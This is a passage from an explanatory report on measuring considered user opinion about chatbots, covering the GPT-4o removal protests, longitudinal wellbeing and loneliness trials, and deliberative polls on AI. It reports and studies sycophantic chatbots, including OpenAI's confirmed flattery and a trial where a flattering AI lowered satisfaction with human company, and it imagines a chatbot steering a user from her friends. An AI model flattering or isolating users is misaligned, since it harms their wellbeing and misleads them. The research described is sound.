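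| Accurate knowledge | Strong; OpenAI confirmed the flattery | Mixed; the removal was real, but claims about quality were harder to check | Mixed; a test of related models found no significant loss of empathy |
| Similar cases | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Standing commitments | Strong; OpenAI's own specification discouraged sycophancy | Partial; choice and notice are familiar standards, but keeping an old model is not | Partial, for the same reason |
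| Stability across companies and politics | Missing | Missing; users of other companies' companion apps reacted similarly to losses | Missing |
| Willingness to bear a cost | Missing | Partial; access required payment after the return, but why people paid is unknown | Partial; some users worked to build replacements |

Adding up the rows would be a mistake, because most of the gaps reflect missing research rather than failed tests. The evidence that the April complaints reflected a considered norm is strongest for accurate knowledge and standing commitments. It is less clear whether the critics applied their standard consistently. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery is common among chatbots, so a follow-up study could have asked April's critics whether they objected to it in the chatbots they still used.

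The August protest extended beyond people emotionally attached to GPT-4o. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 27.2% of posts on that Reddit forum after GPT-5's launch complained about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. Of these 1,332 posts, 406 (about 30%) also involved therapy, companionship or other emotional engagement. But members of a ChatGPT forum are not a random sample of users, and Lai warns that people who post publicly may exaggerate or stylize their grief and outrage for effect.

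Across the subreddits that Rahimzadeh and colleagues studied, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points around GPT-5's release. It rose by 16.0 points around the release of DeepSeek's R1, largely because new users ran into errors and downtime. So a surge of negative posts may have little to do with any norm. After GPT-5.1, several of the main complaints about GPT-5 became much less common. OpenAI may have addressed the objections, or people may have adjusted or lost interest, but Reddit posts alone are not enough to tell which.

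The GPT-4o protests combined a demand to keep a particular model with a more general claim that a company should not withdraw a tool people depend on without giving them notice or a choice. The general claim is a better candidate for a considered norm, because people who never used GPT-4o could accept it and apply it to other products. Some posts also made this claim without citing attachment to the model. Wu found that 34% of the posts that mentioned users' rights and fair treatment gave no other reason, a higher share than for any other main reason.

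Posting still peaked around the February retirement, so OpenAI's two weeks' notice evidently did not satisfy the campaigners, although losing the model for good may also have made them angrier. A month later, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT. People who believed in a general right to notice and choice should have cared about that removal too, but a collection of #keep4o posts cannot show whether they did.

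### The case for outrage

The seven signs favor people who are calm, well informed and free to keep protesting, and these are not always the people with the best reason to object. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) challenges the common reply that anger at injustice is counterproductive, as she and Law (2025) explain in an interview of the same title. She argues that anger can be apt, meaning that it fits what happened, even if expressing it makes matters worse. Telling victims to calm down forces them to choose between responding fittingly to an injustice and protecting their own interests, and she considers this choice a further injustice.

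On this view, a parent who is furious about how a chatbot spoke to her suicidal child may be responding correctly, even if her posts spread because outrage attracts attention. Srinivasan argues, according to Aeon, that anger can also help victims understand their situation. A user who feels angry after months of agreeable conversation may only then notice that the chatbot has been steering her away from her friends. Likes and shares can then help her find others with the same experience. Brady and colleagues themselves note that outrage is important to collective action.

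This defense does not make every angry reaction evidence of wrongdoing. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds Srinivasan persuasive but points out that judging whether anger is apt requires an independent theory of what counts as a moral violation. One user may be furious that a chatbot insulted a minority, and another that it refused to. A developer can't tell from the anger alone who is right, but it also can't dismiss either complaint just for being angry.

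Srinivasan's account also requires a person to be angry because of the fact that justifies her anger. In *Oppositional Anger*, Fakhoury (2021) rejects this requirement for anger at systemic injustice. If Fakhoury is right, a protest can be appropriate even when the protesters explain it badly. The criteria about knowledge and similar cases should therefore apply to the strongest argument for an objection as well as to the explanations people post. A developer who finds that users are mistaken about why a chatbot changed should still ask whether the change wronged them.

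Breadth needs a similar correction, because many current norms began with a few objectors. Early opponents of slavery had little support in many societies, and they challenged commitments those societies already had. Researchers should therefore look at how widely the reasons for an objection persuade people, rather than how many people are already angry. They could present the objection and the best reply to people outside the protest, and ask which they find convincing. When a complaint conflicts with existing commitments, the developer should examine both.

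The persistence test is the easiest to abuse. A company can wait until people with jobs, illnesses or children give up, while well-funded groups and people with more free time continue. The people the system harmed most may have stopped using it. A fairer test would follow a sample of the original complainants, pay them for their time and ask whether they still object. Researchers should count people they cannot reach as unknown, not as satisfied. Measures of sacrifice should also account for people's means, since an unpaid hour or a canceled subscription is harder on someone with little money.

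The seven signs help a developer judge whether the public holds a standard about matters such as warmth or moralizing, where a mistake usually does limited harm. A developer should investigate a credible report of serious harm immediately, without applying these tests first, and a single case can be enough. If a user sends a transcript in which a chatbot told her to stop taking insulin, the developer should fix the fault whether or not anyone else complains.

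## Wellbeing measured over weeks and months

Some harms lead to neither a complaint nor a bad rating. Suppose a man who used to phone his sister for recipes starts asking a chatbot instead. The recipes are good, so he clicks thumbs-up, and it doesn't occur to him to complain that he and his sister talk less. A developer could discover the change only by collecting longitudinal data, which here means asking people about their lives before they use a system and again weeks or months later. Ratings, even late ones, only record what users think of the chatbot, whereas longitudinal data can cover parts of their lives that they don't connect with it.

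### Four outcomes

A team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the best-known trial of this kind. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, measured four outcomes with standard questionnaires:

- Loneliness is the feeling of being isolated, however much contact a person has with others.
- Socializing is actual contact with family and friends.
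- Emotional dependence is distress at being separated from the chatbot, together with a sense of needing it.
- Problematic use is excessive or compulsive use that harms a person's health or social life.

These outcomes can change independently, since someone can feel lonely around other people or see fewer people without feeling lonely. After a week, participants averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. Most people's scores therefore had little room to fall, and a rise among a few people would barely change the average.

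### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The 981 people who completed the trial talked to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each pairing a way of communicating with a kind of topic. People used text, a professional-sounding voice or a more expressive voice. They discussed anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal one such as how history shaped modern technology.

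In the October 2025 revision of their abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of these conditions, although the conversations differed. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, regardless of condition.

Fang and colleagues claimed more in the original version of the paper, from March 2025. They wrote that people who used voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, and that heavy use erased the advantage. They had adjusted for each person's daily use of the chatbot, but the conditions affected daily use, which averaged 4.35 minutes with text and 6.16 minutes with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the assignment changed can undo the benefit of random assignment, because people who talk for ten minutes by text may differ from people who talk for ten minutes by voice. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence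 that voice chatbots protect against loneliness is relying on the superseded version.

After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. But everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Using data from the same trial, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that daily conversations still shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans for discussing personal issues, but only when the conversations turned personal. In separate experiments, people became more willing to choose AI support after five minutes of it, even if they had asked for a human.

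OpenAI also studied how people used ChatGPT outside the trial. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers on over 3 million conversations to find emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the model calling someone by a pet name. They collected 4,076 survey replies and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Most of these people rarely or never showed a given cue, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the cues mostly held steady or declined, but they increased in a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in these people's lives had caused the increase.

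### Trials with a comparison group

To learn whether a chatbot changes people's lives, researchers need a comparison group that does something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, which covers how people feel about their relationships and place in a community. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

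Guingrich and Graziano also asked people whether Replika had helped or harmed their relationships. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported more positive effects but did not score significantly higher or lower on social health. When a developer asks users whether its chatbot has improved their lives, their answers may therefore reflect how they see the chatbot more than any change in their lives.

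When people are asked about their loneliness also matters. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. But in a two-week study described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a bot designed to be a caring friend, or write a one-sentence journal entry each day. Loneliness fell by 9% among those who texted a student, but by only 2% among those who used the bot or kept a journal, according to The Indian Express' *Can AI fix loneliness?*. The bot improved students' mood at the time. One of the researchers, Ruo-Ning Li, said people feel less lonely if asked right after an interaction, but that making someone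 happy for a moment is not that hard.

The researchers warned that their study did not show chatbots to be harmful, and that isolated older people might benefit more than students surrounded by potential friends. A different app design may also help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomized trial of Flourish, an app built to support students' wellbeing. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but significantly faster among students who had the app.

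These trials compare a chatbot with something else, whereas a developer revising a system has to compare two versions of it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to that in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a three-week study of 1,364 people. Three groups discussed personal topics every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, and a fourth used none. People with the flattering AI felt more understood by it and found it more helpful than people with the neutral one did. They also became less satisfied with their social lives, although they spent no less time with others. They rated their interactions with other people at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

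In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose the flattering one to continue with. A developer who relied on that choice would have released the style that left people less satisfied with human company. The difference in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the measure as exploratory, so the result needs confirmation. But a developer could not have found the difference from any rating of the AI, because the people who reported being less satisfied liked the AI.

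### Why heavy use does not settle the cause

Heavy users of chatbots are often lonelier than light users, but this could be true even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are lonely for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and 40% of them use a chatbot heavily, compared with 10% of the other 800. Then 80 of the 160 heavy users (50%) would be lonely, compared with 120 of the 840 light users (14%).

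Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes some of this problem but doesn't account for events during the study. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, without either change causing the other.

Researchers can also survey the same people several times to see which change comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. They surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). An increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. But on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling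 less connected predicted more chatbot use later, while chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) presents the research as a "pretty clear no" on whether chatbots reduce loneliness, and reports that the researchers accounted for major life events such as breakups and moves. But Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. They could not account for every event, and a result that appears on one measure but not on a better one is weak evidence of harm.

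Companion users have shown a similar pattern. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with distinct personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intense or personal use spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human contact, but they measured the later chatbot use, the human contact and the final wellbeing in the same survey, so people may have turned to Character.AI because they were already seeing fewer friends. The indirect associations between use and wellbeing were also tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations, and nearly two thirds of the original group were missing from the second survey.

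### Two weeks without AI

Experiments that randomly assign people to stop using chatbots give better evidence of causation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

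Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also reported more in-person contact and more social support. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Hours of work, emotional state and general psychological wellbeing did not change significantly.

Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and about a fifth had never used AI socially. In their comments, 7.7% of the two-week group described turning to people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, for instance by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. If this explains the result, even a chatbot without warmth or flattery could affect loneliness, because people might ask it for help instead of talking to each other. But 42.3% of the group reported little or no change in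 their social lives.

The trial also gives reason to doubt that time spent with AI is the main problem. People who had used AI for more time each day did not benefit more from stopping, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. One possible explanation is that people gradually work a chatbot into more of their routines.

The result needs replication. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, but the effect they found was a third that size, and trials that barely detect an effect tend to overestimate it. Participants knew how long their break was, which could have influenced their answers. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial excluded people who would have refused that amount, perhaps because they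 had nobody else to talk to.

### Testing a new version on wellbeing

A developer could apply the same methods to a planned revision. Suppose it wants to make a chatbot warmer:

1. Before the trial, the developer publishes the outcomes it will measure, how long the trial will last, which groups of users it will examine separately and the worst result it will accept.
2. It asks users for their consent and randomly assigns those who agree to the current version or the warmer one, without telling them which they have. A third group could agree to go without a chatbot.
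3. Independent researchers survey everyone at the start, after four weeks and after twelve, including people who have stopped using the chatbot.
4. The independent researchers follow the published plan and report the result, whether or not it favors the new version. The developer applies the limit it set in advance.
5. If the version passes, the developer releases it but keeps a randomly chosen group on the old version for another six months. Comparing this held-back group with everyone else can reveal effects that take longer to develop.

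In OpenAI's own research, Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about experiments on emotional wellbeing and consent to take part. An ordinary A/B test doesn't require this.

Publishing the plan limits the developer's ability to choose which results to emphasize. If four outcomes are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Without a published plan, a critic could cite only the false alarm, and a company that wanted to release the version could cite only whichever outcome had improved.

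### How many people a trial needs

Small effects require large trials. Let d be the difference the researchers want to detect, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, each group needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The table applies this formula. It also shows how many people researchers would have to recruit if the same share finished as in the MIT and OpenAI trial (981 of 2,539).

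| Difference (standard deviations) | People needed per group | Recruits per group if 39% finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 6,300 | about 16,300 |
| 0.1 | about 1,600 | about 4,100 |
| 0.3 | about 175 | about 450 |

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by adjusting for people's starting scores. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, each group needs 1 − 0.8² = 36% as many people, or about 2,300 to detect a difference of 0.05.

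Most published trials are too small to rule out modest harm. The MIT and OpenAI trial had about 327 users in each of its three ways of communicating, enough to detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.13 after adjusting for starting scores that correlate at 0.8 with final scores. Guingrich and Graziano's two-group trial could detect differences of 0.45 and 0.27 under the same assumptions. Where these trials found no significant effect, they could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

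A difference of 0.05 in loneliness scores from the MIT and OpenAI trial is what would result if about three people in ten moved one step on one of the eight questions. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reasonably care about a shift that small. It also has more than enough users to detect one, while university researchers usually have too few.

The limit should specify how much harm the trial must rule out. With 6,300 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.035 standard deviations on either side of the measured difference. If measured loneliness is 0.01 higher with the new version, the interval runs from −0.025 to 0.045, and the version passes a limit of 0.05. If loneliness is 0.03 higher, the interval runs from −0.005 to 0.065, and the version fails even though the difference is not statistically significant.

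A rule that blocked only statistically significant harm would reward companies for running small trials. With 300 people per group, the confidence interval extends 0.16 on either side of the estimate, so a version that raised loneliness by 0.1 would usually pass.

### What developers have adopted

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Such tests check a model's replies for signs that it encourages unhealthy attachment. They are quick enough to run before every release, but they can't show how people fare after a month of such replies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that people are talking to one another less, a harm that would not appear in any reply.

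OpenAI has also published the prompts for its emotion classifiers, which other developers can use to look for changes in how people talk to their systems. More signs of dependence after an update would be a good reason to start a trial. However, Phang and colleagues tested the classifiers on only a small set of examples and expect some errors.

Smaller companies have begun to ask users directly. People who use Ash, a chatbot for mental wellbeing, can complete a short questionnaire in the app every two weeks. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) uses these answers to study people's progress over four weeks. The method is cheap, but the study has no comparison group. It also includes only people who answered both at the start and in the fourth week, so it probably leaves out anyone who gave up on Ash because it wasn't helping.

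None of these measures makes a release depend on how users' lives go over several weeks. OpenAI promised in April 2025 to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that people can be satisfied with a chatbot while becoming less satisfied with other people.

### Versions that disappear before the results arrive

Developers can object that a study often outlasts the version it tests. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, about ten weeks apart on average. A trial with four weeks of recruitment, four weeks of use and two weeks of analysis would fill that interval. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT the following March, so a six-month study could not have finished before the model was removed. Shi and colleagues published their analysis of the GPT-4o trial in August 2026, half a year after OpenAI retired the model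 from ChatGPT.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying a trait instead of one version of a model. Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users, and Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much a model flattered them. Their results can inform decisions about any later model with those traits, though a trait may have different effects in a model that is more capable or remembers more. A developer could also reserve long trials for changes to personality, memory or emotional support, and release a fix to the chatbot's arithmetic without a long trial. A held-back group also helps because an effect that becomes clear after six months can still guide the next version.

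### Harm hidden by an average

Average wellbeing can stay about the same while a minority of users gets worse. Suppose a new version increases loneliness by 0.5 standard deviations among 5% of users and reduces it by 0.03 among the rest. Average loneliness falls by 0.0035 standard deviations, so the version appears harmless. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions, which is one reason to look for such a group. That finding is observational, so loneliness may have led these people to use AI companions.

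If researchers specify in advance which users are vulnerable, they can find an effect of this size without a very large trial. By the formula above, 63 vulnerable users per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.5, and a trial with 1,600 users per group would include about 80. But it is hard to know beforehand who is vulnerable, and researchers who instead check dozens of subgroups afterwards will find some apparent harm by chance.

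Very rare disasters could escape even a trial with thousands of people per group, so developers still have to investigate individual reports.

### Who can run the trial

Four of the eleven people who wrote the MIT and OpenAI paper worked at OpenAI, and Shi and colleagues needed the company's cooperation to use its data. A developer that controls the data can decide which questions researchers are able to ask. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and neither paper promotes ChatGPT.

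Outside researchers can run many experiments without the developer's permission. Zhao and colleagues blocked ChatGPT with a browser extension, and Ibrahim and colleagues used written instructions to create different styles of AI. But only the developer can randomly assign users to a version it has not yet released. To test a release candidate independently, researchers therefore need the company to give them access to the candidate and the resulting data, under terms that do not let it block publication. Participants would also have to agree to share their data, though researchers can often use survey answers and measures of how much people use the AI, without reading private conversations.

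### Choosing what does not raise wellbeing

Even a perfect trial of wellbeing would not measure what people value on reflection. A law student who studies with a chatbot every evening for six months might see her friends less and feel lonelier, but pass her exam and be willing to make the same choice again. A developer that withdrew the chatbot because it increased loneliness would override a value she holds even after experiencing that loneliness.

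Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence of what people choose after time away. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the one-day group. This could mean that people had compared both ways of living and preferred the one with less AI. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages or time spent. The two-week group may have wanted to use AI less but not managed to, or may have overestimated how much they had cut down.

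Asking people about the results would give more direct evidence. A developer could tell participants that a version made users slightly lonelier on average, show them how their own answers had changed, and let them choose which version to keep. If the law student still chose the chatbot, the company would have reason to warn other users about loneliness, but not to take the choice away from her.

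## Opinion after deliberation compared with first reactions

A user can decide for herself whether a chatbot is worth some extra loneliness. But a developer also sets defaults for everyone, and someone who has thought only about her own case may not know how a default affects a teenager or a person in crisis. A deliberative poll measures how people's views change once they have heard one another's arguments. Researchers survey a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts.

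### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in the late 1980s. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The organizers draw a random sample of the relevant population and survey it before giving anyone information.
2. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the topic checks the briefing materials, which give arguments for and against each proposal.
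3. The organizers randomly assign participants to small groups. Trained moderators make sure that each group covers both sides, and they keep their own views to themselves.
4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of experts with opposing views.
5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in confidence. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without the briefing or the discussion.

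Ordinary surveys don't include deliberation, so they may record opinions that people formed as they answered. Open consultations include only people who choose to respond. In an online vote, people can judge a proposal without meeting anyone who would lose by it. Citizens' juries and assemblies deliberate, but they work towards a joint recommendation, which can put pressure on people who disagree. In a deliberative poll, participants don't have to reveal their final opinions to the group.

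Discussion seems to contribute to the opinion changes seen in deliberative polls. Fishkin and colleagues report that in polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. This is another reason not to rely on a brief notice to test whether a preference is considered.

### America in One Room

The best-known recent deliberative poll took place in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 523 registered voters from across the United States discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They and a control group of 844 rated the same 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

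Republicans and Democrats had been sharply divided on 26 of the proposals, and on 20 of those the two parties' average positions moved significantly closer. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Republican support for DACA, a program that protects people whose parents brought them to the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. The control group barely changed. NORC, the research organization that recruited the sample, reports in *America in One Room* that Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats by 14.

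Most of the change in policy views did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants' average score fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but ten months later it had risen back to 4.01. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell back to 4.34. The long-term effect on policy views appears to vanish when participants are compared with the control group.

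Participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's a year later. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", since participants also followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to consider their own opinions worth hearing. However, participants were better educated and slightly more liberal than the control group from the start. The researchers tried to account for such differences with a statistical model, but a gap this large after one weekend of deliberation needs replication.

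Fishkin and colleagues argue that the return to earlier policy views does not undermine the method, because a deliberative poll is meant to measure what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. This defense works if participants simply forgot what they had learned. But some may have dropped their new opinions after testing them against events, in which case the later view is the more reflective one.

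A follow-up survey ten months later could help distinguish these explanations. Before asking for opinions, researchers could remind a random half of the participants of the main arguments, including the ones they had found convincing. If the reminded half returned to the views they had held after deliberation, forgetting would be the more likely explanation. If both halves gave the same answers, participants had probably changed their minds again.

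### Meta's forum on chatbots

Through its work with Stanford University, Meta became the first private company to initiate a deliberative poll to collect opinions relevant to its products, according to Democracy Technologies. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on an October 2023 forum about how chatbots should treat their users. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another 1,108 people formed the control groups. Participants met by video in small groups, where software managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet members and intervened if someone was uncivil.

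The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the change in participants' average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, minus the change in the control group's.

| Proposal | Country | In favor before | In favor after | Change beyond control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | United States | 43.7% | 34.0% | −0.60 |
| Use past conversations without telling the user | Brazil | 41.6% | 30.2% | −1.15 |
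| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | Spain | 74.6% | 87.8% | +0.99 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | Spain | 45.9% | 61.5% | +0.70 |
| Use emotional cues to offer support if the user knows | Germany | 67.0% | 76.3% | +0.62 |
| Use emotional cues to offer support if the user knows | United States | 54.8% | 61.3% | +0.15 (not significant) |
| Allow friendly companionship only, not romance | United States | 67.6% | 72.8% | +0.25 (not significant) |

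Opinion shifted most clearly on consent. Before the forum, 43.7% of American participants favored letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user, and 35.7% opposed it. Afterwards, 34.0% favored it and 51.8% opposed it. A company that relied on the first survey would have misjudged what participants thought after hearing the arguments.

Participants also became less keen on constant reminders that they were talking to a bot. Before the forum, 33.6% of American participants wanted a chatbot to say it was a bot in every response, and afterward 19% did. More people preferred a notice at sign-up or from time to time. Deliberation therefore did not make participants more cautious on every question, although it did make them stricter about secret use of their data.

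Support for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship was above 70% in all four countries after the forum, and in three of them it had not changed significantly compared with the control group. These participants kept their view after hearing the case against it, so a developer has better reason to rely on their answers than on the same percentage in an ordinary survey.

Without control groups, the forum would have seemed to change more opinions than it did. German participants' rating of chatbots that seem as human as possible without the user's knowledge fell by 0.69, but the control group's also fell, by 0.50. In Brazil, support for using emotional cues rose by the same amount, about half a point, in both groups. Perhaps the first survey prompted people to think about the topic, or they read about chatbots in the weeks between the surveys.

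The researchers compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each country and found significant differences on 4 in the United States, 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany and 11 in Spain. If deliberation had no effect, about 2 of the 36 would be significant by chance in each country, so the forum probably changed some opinions, although any single difference could be due to chance. The German results need particular care because participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 proposals before deliberation. For example, German participants initially gave romantic use by informed users an unusually low rating, and unusually low ratings tend to move towards the average when measured again.

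The first survey recorded people's general opinions, not their reactions to a conversation they had just had, and many participants had little or no experience of chatbots. The forum is therefore good evidence that arguments can change such opinions, but only indirect evidence of what people who click thumbs-up would think on reflection.

### The industry-wide forum on AI agents

In November 2025, Stanford brought together Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash for a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, 503 people in the United States and India took part. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if an agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing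 an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of assuming them.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Both summaries give participants' final opinions but not how much those opinions had changed, and neither names a product that a company changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already priorities for the company. Companies can easily end up using a forum to support their existing plans if they do not say beforehand which decisions it could change.

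Stanford has announced a larger forum with more companies for 2026. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll using the same method, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers.

### Public input without group discussion

Deliberative polls are slow and expensive, so developers have also tried methods in which people contribute separately. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, on Collective Constitutional AI. Tech Policy Press reports that about 1,000 people helped draft principles for a chatbot. They voted on short statements online and could add their own for others to vote on. Anthropic then trained one model on the statements with broad support and another on principles written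 by its staff. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

Anthropic took a principle about respecting disability rights from the public's statements in this project and added it to the set it used to train its Claude 3 models. The change is modest, but we can trace it from the participants to a released system, which is rarely possible with public consultation. However, the participants never had to answer one another's objections, so a statement could succeed because it sounded agreeable, and its supporters might have disagreed about what it required in a difficult conversation.

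In OpenAI's collective alignment project of August 2025, more than 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible responses to specific contested prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their judgements with its Model Spec, revised the document in some of the places where they differed, and postponed or declined other changes. Participants could see exactly what they were judging, which reduces the problem of vague principles. But they gave considered explanations of their first judgements, without hearing why others had ranked the responses differently.

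Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, who define values as criteria for choosing, tried to collect people's judgements about which values are wiser. In their 2024 trial, a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to divisive prompts, such as a request for advice about abortion. It then described what each person thought worth paying attention to. Participants also read stories about someone who had moved from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", a network whose arrows point from each value to those that people considered wiser in the same situation.

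The moral graph differs from a vote because a value with few initial supporters can still rank above more popular ones if people see it as an improvement on the values they hold. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share considered the graph fair. These answers are evidence that people accept the method, but they don't show that people would live by the values at the end of the arrows. A story about gaining wisdom can also persuade people because of how the chatbot wrote it.

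### The Habermas Machine

Software can also pass arguments between people who never meet. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such a system in 2024. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about the conditions for fair public debate. Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many statements of the group's view, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election and shows the group the leading statements. Members rank them and criticize the winner. The system then writes revised versions, and the group chooses again.

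The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the system's statements as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The successful statements gave noticeable weight to minority criticism, so the system wasn't just repeating the majority's opinion. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample.

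More agreement does not necessarily mean better judgement. The system did not check facts, and participants did not question experts, so a group could come to agree on something false. People may also accept a statement because it leaves out the point they disagree on. If a developer used its own model to summarize the public's objections to that model, participants would need to see the original opinions, because a small omission from the summary could influence what everyone thought the group believed.

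### Quick and slow judgement in the laboratory

Deliberation gives people information and arguments as well as time, but laboratory experiments can test the effect of time alone. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people cooperate more when they decide quickly. Four anonymous players each chose how much of a small sum to put into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each player gained most by keeping the money, but the group gained most if everyone contributed. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least that long. If this result held generally, quick reactions might often be more generous than considered ones.

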